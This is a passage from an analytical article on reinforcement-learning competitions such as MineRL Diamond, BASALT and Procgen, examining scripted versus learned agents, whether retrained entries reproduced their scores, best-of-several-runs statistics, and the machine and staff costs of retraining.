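where R is the total reward in a clip and β sets how reliably the judge picks the clip with more reward. With β = 0 the judge guesses at random. With β = 1, it prefers a clip worth 3 points to one worth 2 about 73 percent of the time. A program can answer any number of new questions like this, so the rerun needs nobody. Unfortunately, it needs R, and the BASALT tasks were chosen because R is hard to write down.

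NotYourRL, the team that placed third in 2021, ran out of time to collect human judgments and used a program to generate preferences instead. The program always ranked a clip of a human above one of the agent, a clip of the agent above one of random behaviour, and a later clip above an earlier one. This step can also be rerun without anybody present. The team used these rankings to train a network to predict rewards. The network picked the higher-ranked clip more than 80 percent of the time on all four tasks, but training on its rewards did not visibly improve the agent. The team therefore left the network out and submitted an agent trained by imitation.

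None of the leading teams in 2021 used live feedback, which Shah and colleagues say made retraining much simpler. In 2022 the organizers did provide contractors, but they don't say which entries used them. The published descriptions of that year's top three methods do not include any live feedback. KAIROS, by then working on a new method that learned partly from people comparing videos of its agent during training, came ninth, slightly below the organizers' own baseline. So the contest provides little evidence of how well an agent trained on live feedback performs when a different person gives the feedback.

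### A waterfall in five steps

*Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes KAIROS's winning 2021 agent as a hybrid of learned and hand-written parts. The team had tried learning the whole task from demonstrations, but the organizers provided only 40 to 80 recordings per task and the resulting agents did poorly.

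The team trained two networks for the agent. The first learned from the 81,888 labelled images to recognize 12 situations in the game, such as facing a cave, standing on a mountain top or looking at open ground. A thirteenth label meant none of these. The second learned to move around by behavioural cloning, separately for each task, after the team had removed everything except movement from the recorded actions.

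People wrote the rest. A state machine, a set of fixed rules for moving from one stage to the next, decided what the agent should do based on what the first network recognized. For the waterfall it worked like this:

1. The learned movement network explores until the other network detects a mountain top.
2. A script builds a few blocks to make the waterfall higher.
3. It looks down and empties the bucket.
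4. It walks away from the water.
5. It turns around and throws a snowball, which ended the episode in the 2021 version.

To build a pen or a house, the agent repeated the actions a human had taken in one of the recordings, rather than learning to build. Another script got it out of the water when it was swimming.

The agent also needed a map to find animals it had seen earlier, but the rules did not allow it to read its position from the game, so the team estimated the position from the agent's actions. An agent walks 4.317 metres per second in Minecraft, or about 0.216 metres per frame, and the program added up these steps in the direction the agent was facing. The method could not reliably detect when the agent was stuck. If it missed this, ten seconds of walking into a wall would put the estimated position off by about 43 metres.

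Second-placed obsidian used far less hand-written behaviour. It used the same imitation algorithm, IQ-Learn, to train a network with memory on the demonstrations for all four tasks. The team still simplified the list of actions, cut moments when the player did nothing, and let the agent end an episode only when it was confident enough. NotYourRL also removed actions such as sneaking and sprinting. The MineRL Diamond research track would have banned hand-picking actions in this way and, even more clearly, KAIROS's state machine.

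BASALT allowed all of this. The 2021 proposal permitted any approach that stayed within limits on compute and live feedback and did not extract hidden information from the simulator. The 2022 rules explicitly allowed hard-coded rules for moving the player.

### Hybrid, engineered and learned

After the contest, Goecks and colleagues compared their agent with two variants and with recordings of human players. The "engineered" variant explored with random movements instead of the learned movement network. The behavioural cloning variant learned everything from the demonstrations and had no scripts, map or situation recognizer. Seven people made 268 comparisons of videos from the four groups. The table gives TrueSkill ratings based on which player they judged to have completed the task best.

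| Task | Behavioural cloning | Engineered | Hybrid | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 24.32 | 24.29 | 25.14 | 32.90 |
| MakeWaterfall | 15.16 | 23.16 | 26.53 | 24.39 |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 21.87 | 23.56 | 26.49 | 33.89 |
| BuildVillageHouse | 19.83 | 25.81 | 23.81 | 39.05 |
| Average | 20.30 | 24.21 | 25.49 | 32.56 |

The hybrid beat behavioural cloning on every task, and by a wide margin on the waterfall task. Its lead over the engineered agent is much less certain. The average difference is 1.28 points, less than the uncertainty the team gives for either score, and the engineered agent did better on the house task. The 268 comparisons were spread over four tasks and six possible pairings, so each pair was compared only about eleven times per task.

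The judges rated the hybrid above the recorded human players on the waterfall task, though those players were not always able or willing to do the task as described and took longer to choose a good spot.

The name "engineered" is slightly misleading, because that variant kept the situation recognizer, a network trained on images that people had labelled. The comparison shows that learned movement added little to the agent. Nobody tested the agent without the recognizer, so the comparison can't show how much the labels contributed. The labels were also human feedback, and the scripts depended on the recognizer to start them, so KAIROS's result can't be credited to scripting alone.

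Still, scripting explains a lot of KAIROS's win. KAIROS scored 2.81 on the waterfall task in the official contest but averaged about −0.05 on the other three tasks. Without the waterfall, it would have come fourth. Obsidian and NotYourRL were more consistent. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that another round of judging might have reordered the top three.

### Why any method was allowed

The organizers mainly argued that people who build AI systems in the real world face no such restrictions. If the goal is to complete a task for which nobody can write a reward, any method that works counts as progress. There were also practical advantages. Participants asked hardly any questions about the rules in 2021, unlike in MineRL Diamond, and reviewers did not have to decide how much human knowledge was too much.

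The organizers hoped that having four different tasks would discourage teams from scripting each one, but it didn't discourage the winners. The organizers chose the tasks because rewards for them are hard to write, but the behaviour for some of them is fairly easy to script. For example, a team can script an agent to climb a mountain and empty its bucket without defining what makes a waterfall beautiful.

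GoUp won in 2022 with much the same approach that KAIROS had used in 2021. It used a VPT model to move around, trained several networks to recognize caves, animals, flat ground and mountain tops, and wrote scripts for the rest. Its program built houses by running fixed sequences of actions for pillars, walls and doors. GoUp averaged 0.73 and second-place UniTeam 0.13, while two human players scored 2.17 and 2.43.

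The objection is that such a result shows little about learning from human feedback, which was the point of the contest. A team might score higher because it had a better learning method or because it wrote a better building script. Retraining doesn't help to separate these explanations, because the submitted code contains both the method and the script. The retraining test also gets easier to pass as more of the agent is scripted, since retraining doesn't change the scripts.

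Milani and colleagues discuss this conflict between the contest's intent and its leaderboard. They responded by giving additional prizes for interesting research. KAIROS received one in 2022 for its entry with live feedback, despite its low score. These prizes resemble the jury prize that organizers of the first MineRL contest had rejected as too subjective when they argued for retraining. They are a reasonable compromise, but researchers still can't use the main ranking to decide which learning method to use.

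### BASALT after the competitions

The organizers later turned the tasks into a permanent benchmark. *BEDD*, by Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, provides nearly 14,000 videos of people doing the tasks and 3,049 comparisons from the 2022 judging. Researchers can train an agent, record it in the same worlds and have people compare it with the old entries. The recommended practices require human judges for the final evaluation and forbid changes to the environments. They allow hand-picked actions if every method in the comparison gets them. They do not call for anyone else to retrain the agent, and the worlds used for testing are now public.

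The same work shows that human judges are still useful because they assess qualities that a count of waterfalls doesn't measure. GoUp's agent made waterfalls almost as often as humans did, but judges rated it poorly on everything else, including its choice of location and the quality of its picture.

*Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reused the tasks to test an agent called Mirror. Its video model, trained on recordings of people, generates the next few frames of what a competent player might see. A second network, which starts from random weights, predicts which actions would produce those frames. The agent tries those actions with some random variation, and the second network learns from what actually happens.

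They report that after five hours (360,000 steps) of practice in the game, Mirror had the highest success rates on the cave and waterfall tasks. Across the benchmark, it outperformed every tested method that did not rely on hand-written heuristics. The exclusion presumably means that GoUp's scripts still did better on at least one of the village tasks.

Ryu and colleagues trained Mirror themselves, and it could not have entered the 2022 contest. Its video model's 14 billion parameters take up 28 GB at two bytes each, while the contest's graphics card had 12 GB of memory. The model also learned from 2,946 hours of Minecraft video, and the contest banned outside models trained on Minecraft. But rerunning Mirror's practice phase would avoid the main difficulty with live feedback, because all the human input is in the recordings. The team has promised to release the video model's code and weights,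 so another group with enough hardware could repeat the five hours of practice without hiring anyone to answer questions.

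## Whether retrained agents reproduced their earlier scores

Reproducing a result can mean that the code finishes running on somebody else's machine, or that it gives a similar score, either under the same conditions or in a changed environment. Code that depends on a lucky seed, for example, may finish every run but score badly in most of them.

Every competition that retrained agents tested whether the training code would run to completion. MineRL Diamond also gave the finalists a second score, but always in a changed version of the game. A team's score could therefore fall because training was unstable or because the code fitted the public version too closely, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

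| Competition | Does the code finish? | Similar score under the same conditions? | Similar score in a changed environment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MineRL Diamond, 2019 to 2021 | Tested | Not tested | Tested, but teams could change their code first |
| Procgen 2020 | Tested | Three training runs for each finalist, but only the best counted | Trained on secret games, with no earlier score to compare |
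| BASALT 2021 | Tested for prize contenders | Organizers compared behaviour, not scores | Not tested |

### Scores in both rounds

The next table includes two of the 2019 finalists, whose scores Milani and colleagues report. It also includes every team with a published score in both rounds of the 2020 contest or the 2021 research track.

| Year | Team | Round one | Round two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
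| 2019 | CDS | 29.62 | 61.61 | +108% |
| 2019 | UEFDRL | 21.70 | 17.90 | −18% |
| 2020 | HelloWorld | 19.84 | 39.55 | +99% |
| 2020 | NoActionWasted | 16.48 | 12.79 | −22% |
| 2020 | michal_opanowicz | 9.29 | 13.29 | +43% |
| 2020 | cit-ec.de (later disqualified) | 6.40 | 72.51 | +1,033% |
| 2020 | BeepBoop | 3.11 | 1.97 | −37% |
| 2021 | X3 | 68.12 | 76.97 | +13% |
| 2021 | SneakySquids | 22.54 | 14.35 | −36% |
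| 2021 | zhongguodui | 11.08 | 8.84 | −20% |
| 2021 | WinOrGoHome | 10.55 | 22.97 | +118% |

Excluding cit-ec.de, which also changed tracks between the rounds, five teams improved and five got worse. Three of the five that improved roughly doubled their scores. Identical code would rarely do that in a harder setting, so most of those gains probably come from work the teams did between the rounds. The table is therefore poor evidence about reproducibility, but it does show that retrained agents could score highly, and X3 did well in both rounds.

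Two teams are known to have changed their code. BeepBoop entered the organizers' SQIL baseline, an imitation learning program, in round one and replaced it with its own methods in round two. Its round-one score of 3.11 is close to the 2.94 that Guss and colleagues list for the same baseline. If the team trained its own copy, this is about the cleanest replication in the contest, although it was unplanned and the agent was weak.

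The other is UEFDRL, a University of Eastern Finland team that came fifth in 2019. Its members describe their entry, which used only behavioural cloning, in *Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning* (Kanervisto, Karttunen and Hautamäki, 2020). They chose this method when they saw that the organizers would retrain the finalists, because they thought reinforcement learning might be too unreliable from one run to the next.

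Between the rounds, UEFDRL added a replay buffer, a store of 500,000 recorded moments from which the program drew training examples at random. Before that, the program read consecutive frames from the recordings, so many examples in a batch were nearly the same. The buffer made the training error about four times steadier, but the score fell from 21.70 to 17.90.

The round-one agent made a wooden pickaxe in half of the games in which it got a crafting table, while the round-two agent did so in only a fifth. Once it had a wooden pickaxe, however, the round-two agent more reliably collected stone and made a stone pickaxe. The 18 percent drop in the average score therefore combines a large decline in one skill with an improvement in another.

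CraftRL, which came fourth in 2019, may have scored lower because the game was changed. The team's project page, *MineRL Competition 2019*, gives its final score as 23.81 and its average reward in "the train/val environment" as "50/70", which seems to mean 50 in one version of the game and 70 in another. The final score was less than half of either figure. The new textures and actions could explain the drop, but so could a lucky result in the team's own tests or an unlucky training run.

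Some gaps went in the opposite direction. In UEFDRL's own tests, its round-two code averaged roughly 9 to 13 points, well below the 17.90 the organizers gave it. Kanervisto, Karttunen and Hautamäki could not explain the difference, and other participants privately told them they had seen the same thing. An October 2019 thread on AIcrowd's forum is also titled "The evaluation result does not match my local testing". So an agent might score differently on two machines even in the public version of the game.

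### Finalists without a second score

Many strong teams from round one do not appear in the round-two results. In 2019 the top three teams, MeatMountain, xt and shadowyzy, are all missing. In 2020 five of the top nine are missing, including CU-SF, which came fourth. In 2021 six of the top ten are missing, including PA-P, which came second with 54.94 points.

In 2020 only seven teams scored above zero in round two, and Guss and colleagues list all seven. CU-SF and the other teams missing from that list therefore scored zero, submitted nothing or lost their place. In 2021 nine teams scored above zero, but Kanervisto and colleagues name only the top six. The lowest score on their list, which also includes four entries from 2020, is 5.16. If PA-P was one of the three unnamed teams, its score fell by at least nine-tenths.

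Neither report gives a reason for any of these absences, and Milani and colleagues give none for 2019. An absent team may have been disqualified in 2021, because the organizers removed some teams for breaking rules and did not name those teams. A team might also have lost interest or decided it had no chance of a prize.

Technical failure is also possible, since teams that did well had failed submissions. Part of the 2019 submission log on AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2019 : MineRL Competition* appears to come from round two, because several scores match the final results. Two of its ten runs failed, both from accounts that can't be matched to a team. UEFDRL also had a failed submission, according to its entrant's AIcrowd profile. In 2020, a HelloWorld submission failed shortly before another succeeded.

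UEFDRL reports a fifth-place finish among ten teams in 2019, although 13 had advanced to the final. Three finalists may have finished without a score. That would fit the three missing leaders, but nothing confirms that they were the same teams.

These gaps make it impossible to calculate the most useful figure, the share of finalists' submissions that worked when somebody else ran the code. In 2020, 36 teams advanced and seven scored above zero, so the share could be anywhere from about a fifth, if all 36 submitted code, to 100%, if only those seven did.

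Guss and colleagues write that many of the top algorithms from round one also achieved impressive scores in round two. Four of round one's nine best teams appear in the final results. Apart from cit-ec.de, these teams did respectably, but three of nine is fewer than "many" suggests.

### Two ways of dealing with doubtful scores

Before retraining began, the 2019 organizers set out to rerun the top entries affected by the reward loop in older MineRL software. In the forum thread *Announcement*, one entrant asked whether the leaderboard would change or still show "the old, perhaps wrong, results". The organizers then opened a new phase, Round 1.5, and kept the earlier scores only as an archive.

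This check compared scores from two versions of the software and did not require retraining an agent. Another entrant tried to install version 0.2.5, the first without the loop, but the available versions skipped from 0.2.2 to 0.2.6. A small obstacle like this can stop a replication years later, when nobody remembers which version produced the score.

The 2020 rules on AIcrowd called for comparing uploaded and retrained agents at the end of round one, which would have tested reproducibility more directly. A team whose two "performance distributions" disagreed would lose its place unless it appealed successfully.

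The rules don't define how much the retrained agent's scores must differ from the original's to count as disagreement, and this is hard to define. If the organizers compared 200 games played by each agent, an ordinary statistical test could show that the two agents differ. But honest runs of the same code with different seeds often produce agents that differ, so relying on this test would lead the organizers to accuse innocent teams. To know how much difference to allow, they would have to retrain each entry several times. They also planned to use the validation version of the recordings and the game, so an honest entry could do worse because the textures had changed. Teams therefore needed their right of appeal.

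The organizers probably never applied this rule. Guss and colleagues mention no removals or appeals under it. The rule was designed to fill 15 places in the main track and five in the demonstrations-only track, but all 36 teams with a score above zero advanced, so places were not limited. The organizers have not linked cit-ec.de's later disqualification to mismatched scores.

### When to stop training

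The UEFDRL team had expected imitation to give steady results. After the contest, the team used its round-two code to train six agents, three of them for longer than the others, and tested each one repeatedly during training, averaging every test over 200 games. The agents stopped improving consistently after about two million updates (adjustments of the network), but their scores kept rising and falling. By choosing when to stop training, the team could get 13.1 points instead of 9.5, an increase of 38 percent.

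Kanervisto, Karttunen and Hautamäki report that this difference is statistically significant, which may be too confident. They picked it out from a long series of tests, and the best and worst of many noisy measurements will differ even if the agent stays the same. They report a spread of 10 to 16 points between individual games, apparently as a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average). If so, an average over 200 games has a standard error of 0.7 to 1.1 points. The gap they found was 3.6 points, and if they had tested one unchanging agent 20 times, the highest and lowest results would have differed by about 2.6 to 4.2 points on average.

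Another experiment is better evidence that the agents really differed. Adding hand-written crafting actions to the three agents with shorter training raised their scores by 30, 37 and 92 percent. The same code had produced one agent that crafting held back far more than the others. With the hand-written actions, that agent reached 291 points in three of its 200 games, and those three games contributed 4.4 points to its average.

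The 2019 runner-up, mc_rl, found similar instability. In *Scaling Imitation Learning in Minecraft* (Amiranashvili, Dorka and colleagues, 2020), the team trained an improved version of its entry three times in each of several configurations. Errors on the training data and on recordings the network had not seen were nearly identical from run to run, but scores in the game varied and followed neither error. The error on unseen recordings rose during training while the agent got better at playing, because people play Minecraft in too many different ways for a network to predict a new player's choices.

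An imitation program's own error therefore doesn't show when to stop training, so the program has to be tested in the game. Amiranashvili and colleagues saved eight snapshots of the network in each run, tested each for 100 games and kept the best. At full length, those games would take 8 × 100 × 18,000 = 14.4 million frames, over the sample cap of eight million. An entrant could stay within the cap by playing about 55 full games per snapshot, since pure imitation needs no frames for anything else. The rules of the 2020 demonstrations-only track prohibited even that, and teams had to fix the stopping point in advance.

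Scores varied between runs, even with the best snapshot from each run. Across configurations, the standard deviation over three runs ranged from 1.1 to 8.4 points, and average scores ranged from about 28 to 53. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. But choosing the best snapshot probably hides some of the variation, so the scores of agents taken from the end of training would likely vary more.

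In the same paper, the team trained Rainbow, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that uses no demonstrations, on the much easier task of chopping trees. It earned some reward in two of three runs and none in the third. Anyone who had retrained it only once would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of concluding that the code didn't work.

### What the best of several runs adds

The organizers counted each team's best result in round two. The table uses the submission logs to show how much difference this could make, comparing pairs of retrained scores that seem to come from the same entrant in the same round.

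| Year | Entrant | Lower score | Higher score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | UEFDRL | 11.73 | 17.90 | 53% |
| 2019 | karolisram | 4.62 | 7.87 | 70% |
| 2019 | MasterScrat | 3.93 | 6.27 | 60% |
| 2020 | HelloWorld | 18.22 | 39.55 | 117% |
| 2020 | michal_opanowicz | 10.08 | 13.29 | 32% |

The 2020 pairs are less certain. AIcrowd's log does not label the round, but 10.08 is higher than michal_opanowicz's best score in round one, so the run probably belongs to round two. HelloWorld's 18.22 comes from the same part of the log. Any of these teams may also have changed its code between runs, and Karolisram's two runs came from repositories with different names. The logs don't show how much of each difference is due to luck and how much to deliberate changes.

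The effect of luck alone is easy to calculate under simple assumptions. Suppose a learning procedure's scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with average μ and standard deviation σ, and that the runs are independent. The expected value of the best of *n* runs is then

μ + cₙσ, where cₙ = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

Here φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from it falls below x. The integral weights each possible score x by the chance that one of the *n* runs scores x while all the others score lower, and adds up the results.

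| Runs, *n* | Expected gain over the average, cₙ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 standard deviations |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 25 | 1.97 |

With the five submissions allowed in 2019, a procedure that averages 40 points with a standard deviation of 5 would get a best score of about 45.8. Less reliable procedures gain more from repeated submissions, which can change the ranking. Suppose one procedure averages 40 with a standard deviation of 2, and another averages 37 with a standard deviation of 8, which is within the range that mc_rl measured. The best of five runs would be about 42.3 for the first and 46.3 for the second. The less reliable procedure would usually win despite being worse on average, even though the contest was meant to encourage reproducible methods.

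Teams also used different numbers of attempts. Amiranashvili and colleagues say their 42.4 points in the final came from the best of four training runs. A fifth run would have added only 0.13 standard deviations on average. A team with a single successful run could not benefit from choosing the best of several. If only UEFDRL's 11.73-point run had counted, it would have ranked below at least the entry with 15.19 points.

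By the same arithmetic, scores should fall between the rounds even when nothing is wrong. In 2019 teams could submit 25 agents in round one but only five learning procedures in round two. If all of a team's submissions were equally good, the expected score of its best one would drop from 1.97 to 1.16 standard deviations above the average. With a standard deviation of 5 points, that is a loss of 4 points, about as much as UEFDRL lost. Teams improved during round one, so their submissions weren't equally good, but a modest drop in round two is not evidence of cheating or of sensitivity to the new textures.

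There is a reasonable case for counting the best run, since a crash or a faulty machine should not eliminate a good entry after four days of training. The median score would also protect a team against one bad run out of three, and it would not reward erratic training. But it requires at least three runs of the same code, and MineRL teams could submit something new on each attempt.

Procgen came closer to this, since the organizers trained each finalist's code three times in each track. Mohanty and colleagues also took the highest of the three results, but the gain from luck was probably much smaller. Each result was already an average over 20 games, with a separately trained agent for each game. If the luck in different games is independent and about equally large, the average varies about 4.5 (√20) times less than a single game's score. Taking the best of three then adds only 0.19 of a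 single game's standard deviation. Taking the best of three for each game before averaging would have added 0.85.

### Close results and a single success

Small gaps between teams can be meaningless even without variation between training runs. In round two of 2020, michal_opanowicz won the demonstrations-only track with a score of 13.29, ahead of NoActionWasted with 12.79. Over 200 games, that gap of 0.50 comes to 100 points in total. Smelting an iron ingot earns 128 points, so one more ingot in a single game would have put NoActionWasted ahead.

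If the two agents' scores varied between games about as much as UEFDRL's, the standard error of the difference was 1.0 to 1.6 points, two to three times the gap between them. If the same two agents had played another 200 games, NoActionWasted would have had a good chance of coming first. Retraining both would have added more uncertainty. In Procgen's sample-efficiency track, fifth and sixth place were even closer, at 0.6918 and 0.6916 on a scale from 0 to 1.

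HelloWorld's lead over both teams is unlikely to be an accident of scoring, because its 39.55 points are about three times what either of them scored. Counting only the best run may have inflated its score, since its other known run scored 18.22, but that is still higher than either team's score.

Guss and colleagues call the successful entries of 2020 "certifiably reproducible" because the organizers retrained them from scratch. The claim is right in the sense that the submitted code finishes within the limits and can produce an agent of that quality without the team's involvement. Many published results in machine learning are never checked even that much.

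Reproducing an agent's score once is fairly weak evidence that the next person to run the code should expect the same score. Let *p* be the probability that a run reaches a given score. By the usual 95 percent standard, one success in one attempt only rules out values of *p* below 0.05. Three successes in three attempts rule out values below 0.37, and it takes 14 successes in a row to rule out everything below 0.8.

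A successful reproduction is weaker evidence when only the best of several runs counts. A procedure with a 20 percent chance of reaching its winning score in any one run has a 67 percent chance of reaching it at least once in five runs (1 − 0.8⁵). If it does, the organizers will have certified a score that most people who rerun the code once will not get.

Kanervisto, Karttunen and Hautamäki argue that researchers who use imitation learning should report the variation between runs, as they say reinforcement learning researchers already should. Competition organizers could do this without further training if they have already run each submission several times. The Procgen final produced 60 results, three for each of the ten finalists in each of two tracks, from 1,200 trained agents if every run finished. Publishing all 60 results instead of the best 20 would show how closely the same code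 reproduces its score under the same conditions.

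## What retraining cost organizers and entrants

Retraining the same code several times gives a better idea of how reliable it is, but each run adds to the cost, and even one run costs much more than scoring an uploaded agent. At Minecraft's top simulation speed, 100 full-length episodes take about 100 minutes on one copy of the game. A retraining run in 2019 lasted six days, about 86 times as long.

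### Machine time

The organizers' published accounts don't include the cost of retraining, but the competition limits make it possible to calculate a maximum. All the totals below are calculated this way. They are upper bounds because they assume that every team used every attempt and that every run lasted as long as the rules allowed.

| Runs counted | Arithmetic | Upper bound on machine time | Cost at June 2026 prices |
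|---|---|---|---|
| MineRL 2019, 13 finalists | 13 teams × 5 runs × 6 days | 390 machine-days | $8,424 |
| MineRL 2019, ten finalists | 10 teams × 5 runs × 6 days | 300 machine-days | $6,480 |
| Procgen, final | 10 teams × 20 games × 3 trials × 2 tracks × 2 hours | 2,400 hours (100 machine-days) | $7,344 |
| Procgen, earlier rounds | 4,805 submissions × 10 games × 2 hours | 96,100 hours (about 4,000 machine-days) | $294,066 |

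The second row is there because Houghton and colleagues wrote of ten finalists, while Milani and colleagues report that 13 advanced.

The dollar figures are rough because they rely on Microsoft Azure prices from years after the contests, and Procgen ran on Amazon's cloud. *Azure standard nc6 Price* (2026), from the price-tracking site Holori, lists the NC6 machine at $0.90 an hour, and Vantage's *NC6* gives the same price for a machine with one K80. For a machine with one V100, gpu-cost.pages.dev's *Microsoft Azure GPU rental pricing* (2026) lists $3.06 an hour. Some MineRL runs also used the larger NC12, which has two of the same graphics cards as the NC6. If every run had used an NC12 at twice the NC6 price, the ceiling for 2019 would be about $17,000.

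The 2019 organizers had planned for almost exactly this much machine time, though they divided it differently. In their proposal, Guss and colleagues allowed for 20 finalists and four-day runs. They would train each finalist's code five times: once to check it, once to seed the leaderboard, twice for submissions during the round and once at the end, for a total of 400 machine-days. Milani and colleagues report that evaluation did not use more computing than expected.

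The Procgen total for the earlier rounds is a much looser bound because only round two used ten games. If all 4,805 submissions had been warm-up entries, with one game each, they would have needed at most 9,610 hours. Mohanty and colleagues do not say how many submissions each round received.

The submissions reportedly produced over 172,000 checkpoints. If each checkpoint came from a separate two-hour training run, the total would be 344,000 hours, or 39 years on one machine. That is almost certainly too high, because it implies about 36 runs per submission, and no submission before the final had to train on more than ten games. Most runs probably saved several checkpoints.

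### Sponsors and grants

Sponsors covered much of the expense. Microsoft Azure provided the computing for MineRL in 2019. In 2020, Microsoft Research and the *Artificial Intelligence Journal* paid for retraining and scoring, according to Guss and colleagues. Kanervisto and colleagues thank Microsoft and the same journal for financial support in 2021. Amazon Web Services sponsored the computing for Procgen and gave participants cloud credit.

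The 2019 sponsors also helped entrants pay for their own experiments. Fifty people who said they lacked the computing power to take part received $500 each in Azure credit. The proposal had planned 50 grants totaling $40,000, or $800 each. Each finalist team then received $1,500 in credit for round two and $1,200 from Microsoft Research to travel to the conference.

The cloud credit works out to $44,500 and the travel grants to $15,600. The credit alone is more than five times the $8,424 ceiling for retraining, and more than twice what the ceiling would be if every run used the larger machine. So in 2019 the sponsors probably spent more on helping people develop their entries than on retraining them.

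At the 2026 price, $500 pays for about 23 days on an NC6, not quite four full six-day training runs. A finalist's $1,500 pays for 69 days, or about eleven runs. Milani and colleagues think this was enough, since some teams still had credit after the contest and kept working on their methods. The compute cap also saved entrants some money, because a team gained nothing by training its final version for longer than six days.

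However, a team could still spend more on testing ideas before submitting. Kanervisto and colleagues mention a 2021 participant who used up an inclusivity grant and then paid for more computing.

### Why the 2019 results were late

In their 2019 proposal, Guss and colleagues scheduled the end of the final round for 25 October and the results for 12 November, which left 18 days for the last training runs. They planned on four-day runs, but the runs took six days. The organizers also gave competitors more time to submit, which left less time for retraining, so the final results were late.

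In an ordinary contest, organizers who fall behind can rent more or faster machines. Here, extra machines let the organizers train more teams' entries at once, but no single entry could finish in less than six days. Splitting an entry's training across several machines, or moving it to a faster graphics card, would have given it more computation than the rules allowed. Milani and colleagues blame the delay on this restriction, but they decided to keep it because it made results reproducible and encouraged sample efficiency.

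Entrants also had to wait for runs to finish. Five six-day runs take 30 days one after another, but the planned final round was only 25 days long, so a team that wanted to see each score before changing its code could have finished at most four. A crash on the fifth day of a run would have wasted most of a week.

The 2020 results were also late. Microsoft had said that results would come in November or December and that the winning teams would present at NeurIPS on 6 December, but the organizers later scheduled the winners' announcement for February 2021. They haven't said whether retraining caused the delay.

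### Keeping the bill down

The MineRL organizers saved the most by retraining only finalists. In 2019, teams made over 540 submissions in round one. Retraining each one for six days would have taken up to 3,240 machine-days, or about $70,000 at the 2026 price. About 29 machines could have done this over the planned 113 days of round one, so the obstacle was the expense.

Houghton and colleagues note that having few finalists made it affordable to give each team up to five attempts. Ten teams using all five attempts would need 50 training runs, or 300 machine-days. With the same budget, the organizers could have retrained one entry from each of the 47 teams that took part in 2019.

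That would have avoided the weakness of ranking finalists by agents that the teams had trained themselves, but one crash could then have put a team out of the contest. The organizers also could not have known in advance that only 47 teams would take part, since more than a thousand people had registered.

In 2020 the organizers advanced 36 teams, although Guss and colleagues had planned for 20 places across two tracks in that year's proposal. With two submissions per team and four-day runs, the increase raised the maximum retraining time from 160 to 288 machine-days.

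Cloud companies also rent out spare machines cheaply but can take them back at short notice. Holori lists this "spot" price for the NC6 at about $0.17 an hour, less than a fifth of the normal price. If the company takes a machine back on day five, the run is lost unless the team's code can resume from a saved state. The risk is much smaller for Procgen, where an interruption wastes two hours at most.

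### What a fast simulator saves

Collecting Procgen's eight million frames in two hours, including the time spent on learning, requires an average of about 1,100 steps a second across all the copies of a game that a team runs. According to Kanervisto and colleagues, one copy of Minecraft runs at no more than 300 steps a second and uses several processor cores. A team would need at least four copies to keep up, which would leave hardly any computing time for learning.

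The saving in money is smaller than one might expect, because Procgen used more expensive machines and trained a separate agent for each game. These are upper bounds at the 2026 prices:

| Unit of work | Machine time | Cost | Shortest wait for a full-length run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One MineRL submission, 2019 | 144 hours | $130 | 6 days |
| One Procgen submission, warm-up | 2 hours | $6 | 2 hours |
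| One Procgen submission, round one | 8 hours | $24 | 2 hours |
| One Procgen submission, round two | 20 hours | $61 | 2 hours |
| One Procgen finalist, both tracks | 240 hours | $734 | 2 hours |

The last column assumes that the organizers had enough machines to run all of an entry's games and trials at once. A round-two Procgen submission could cost nearly half as much as a MineRL run, but its results could arrive the same afternoon. Testing a finalist fully in Procgen cost more than the $648 for all five of a MineRL team's attempts.

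Running the full test on all 4,805 Procgen submissions would have taken up to 1.15 million V100 hours, or about $3.5 million. To limit spending, the organizers increased the number of games from round to round as they cut the number of teams. Fifty teams were eligible for round two, and ten reached the final. Mohanty and colleagues also kept the eight-million-step limit in the generalization track for "operational reasons", even though that track was meant to test how well agents coped with new levels.

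### Staff time

None of the organizers published how many hours they worked, but their accounts describe a lot of work. Fifteen people from six organizations ran the 2020 MineRL contest. Besides the code review and rule questions, someone had to help teams whose submissions failed to build or run. Guss and colleagues thank AIcrowd's staff for "tireless hours of support" with submissions, and Mohanty and colleagues thank its technical and support teams for making Procgen run smoothly.

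Failed builds could also drive entrants away. Houghton and colleagues found that some participants lost interest when technical problems delayed their submissions, and they recommend written and video demonstrations of how to submit. Milani and colleagues say the standard container format saved them time during evaluation, but entrants still asked for a step-by-step example.

Preferred Networks, a Japanese technology company, wrote baseline programs for entrants to build on. In 2019 it received the game software late and finished the baselines only after the organizers had announced the contest. According to Microsoft, about 40 percent of that year's entries used code from Preferred Networks' library. For 2020, Preferred Networks switched to a different neural-network framework and wrote new baselines that also had to work with the obfuscated data.

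Any contest with a difficult game would require much of this work. Retraining also requires organizers to get entrants' training code to run unattended for days, and the restrictions on hand-written behaviour require them to review that code.

The organizers' labour is hard to price, but it can be compared with the machine bill of $8,424. At an assumed $50 an hour, that sum would pay for about 168 hours of work, roughly a month for one person. Reviewing code, answering questions and repairing submissions over the half-year contest very likely took longer. If so, labour cost more than the computing for retraining, though many of the organizers were academics and company researchers whose time was not in the contest's budget.

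### Effects on participation

Kanervisto and colleagues compare activity in the three MineRL Diamond contests:

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 1,115 | 707 | 468 |
| Teams | 47 | 95 | 59 |
| Submissions | 662 | 490 | 1,190 |
| Entries above zero before the final round, all tracks | 38 | 36 | 55 |
| Entries above zero, excluding the 2021 open track | 38 | 36 | 36 |

Guss and colleagues count 513 submissions in 2020, while the other report counts 490, and neither explains the difference. By either count, teams averaged a little over five submissions each, down from 14 the year before. The organizers had hoped for 1,300 participants and more than 1,000 successful submissions, and got about half as many of each.

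Retraining can't explain the drop, because finalists also faced it in 2019, before the obfuscated data, the stricter rules and the pandemic. It also can't directly explain why only 36 of the 95 teams scored above zero in round one, since the organizers scored those agents as submitted.

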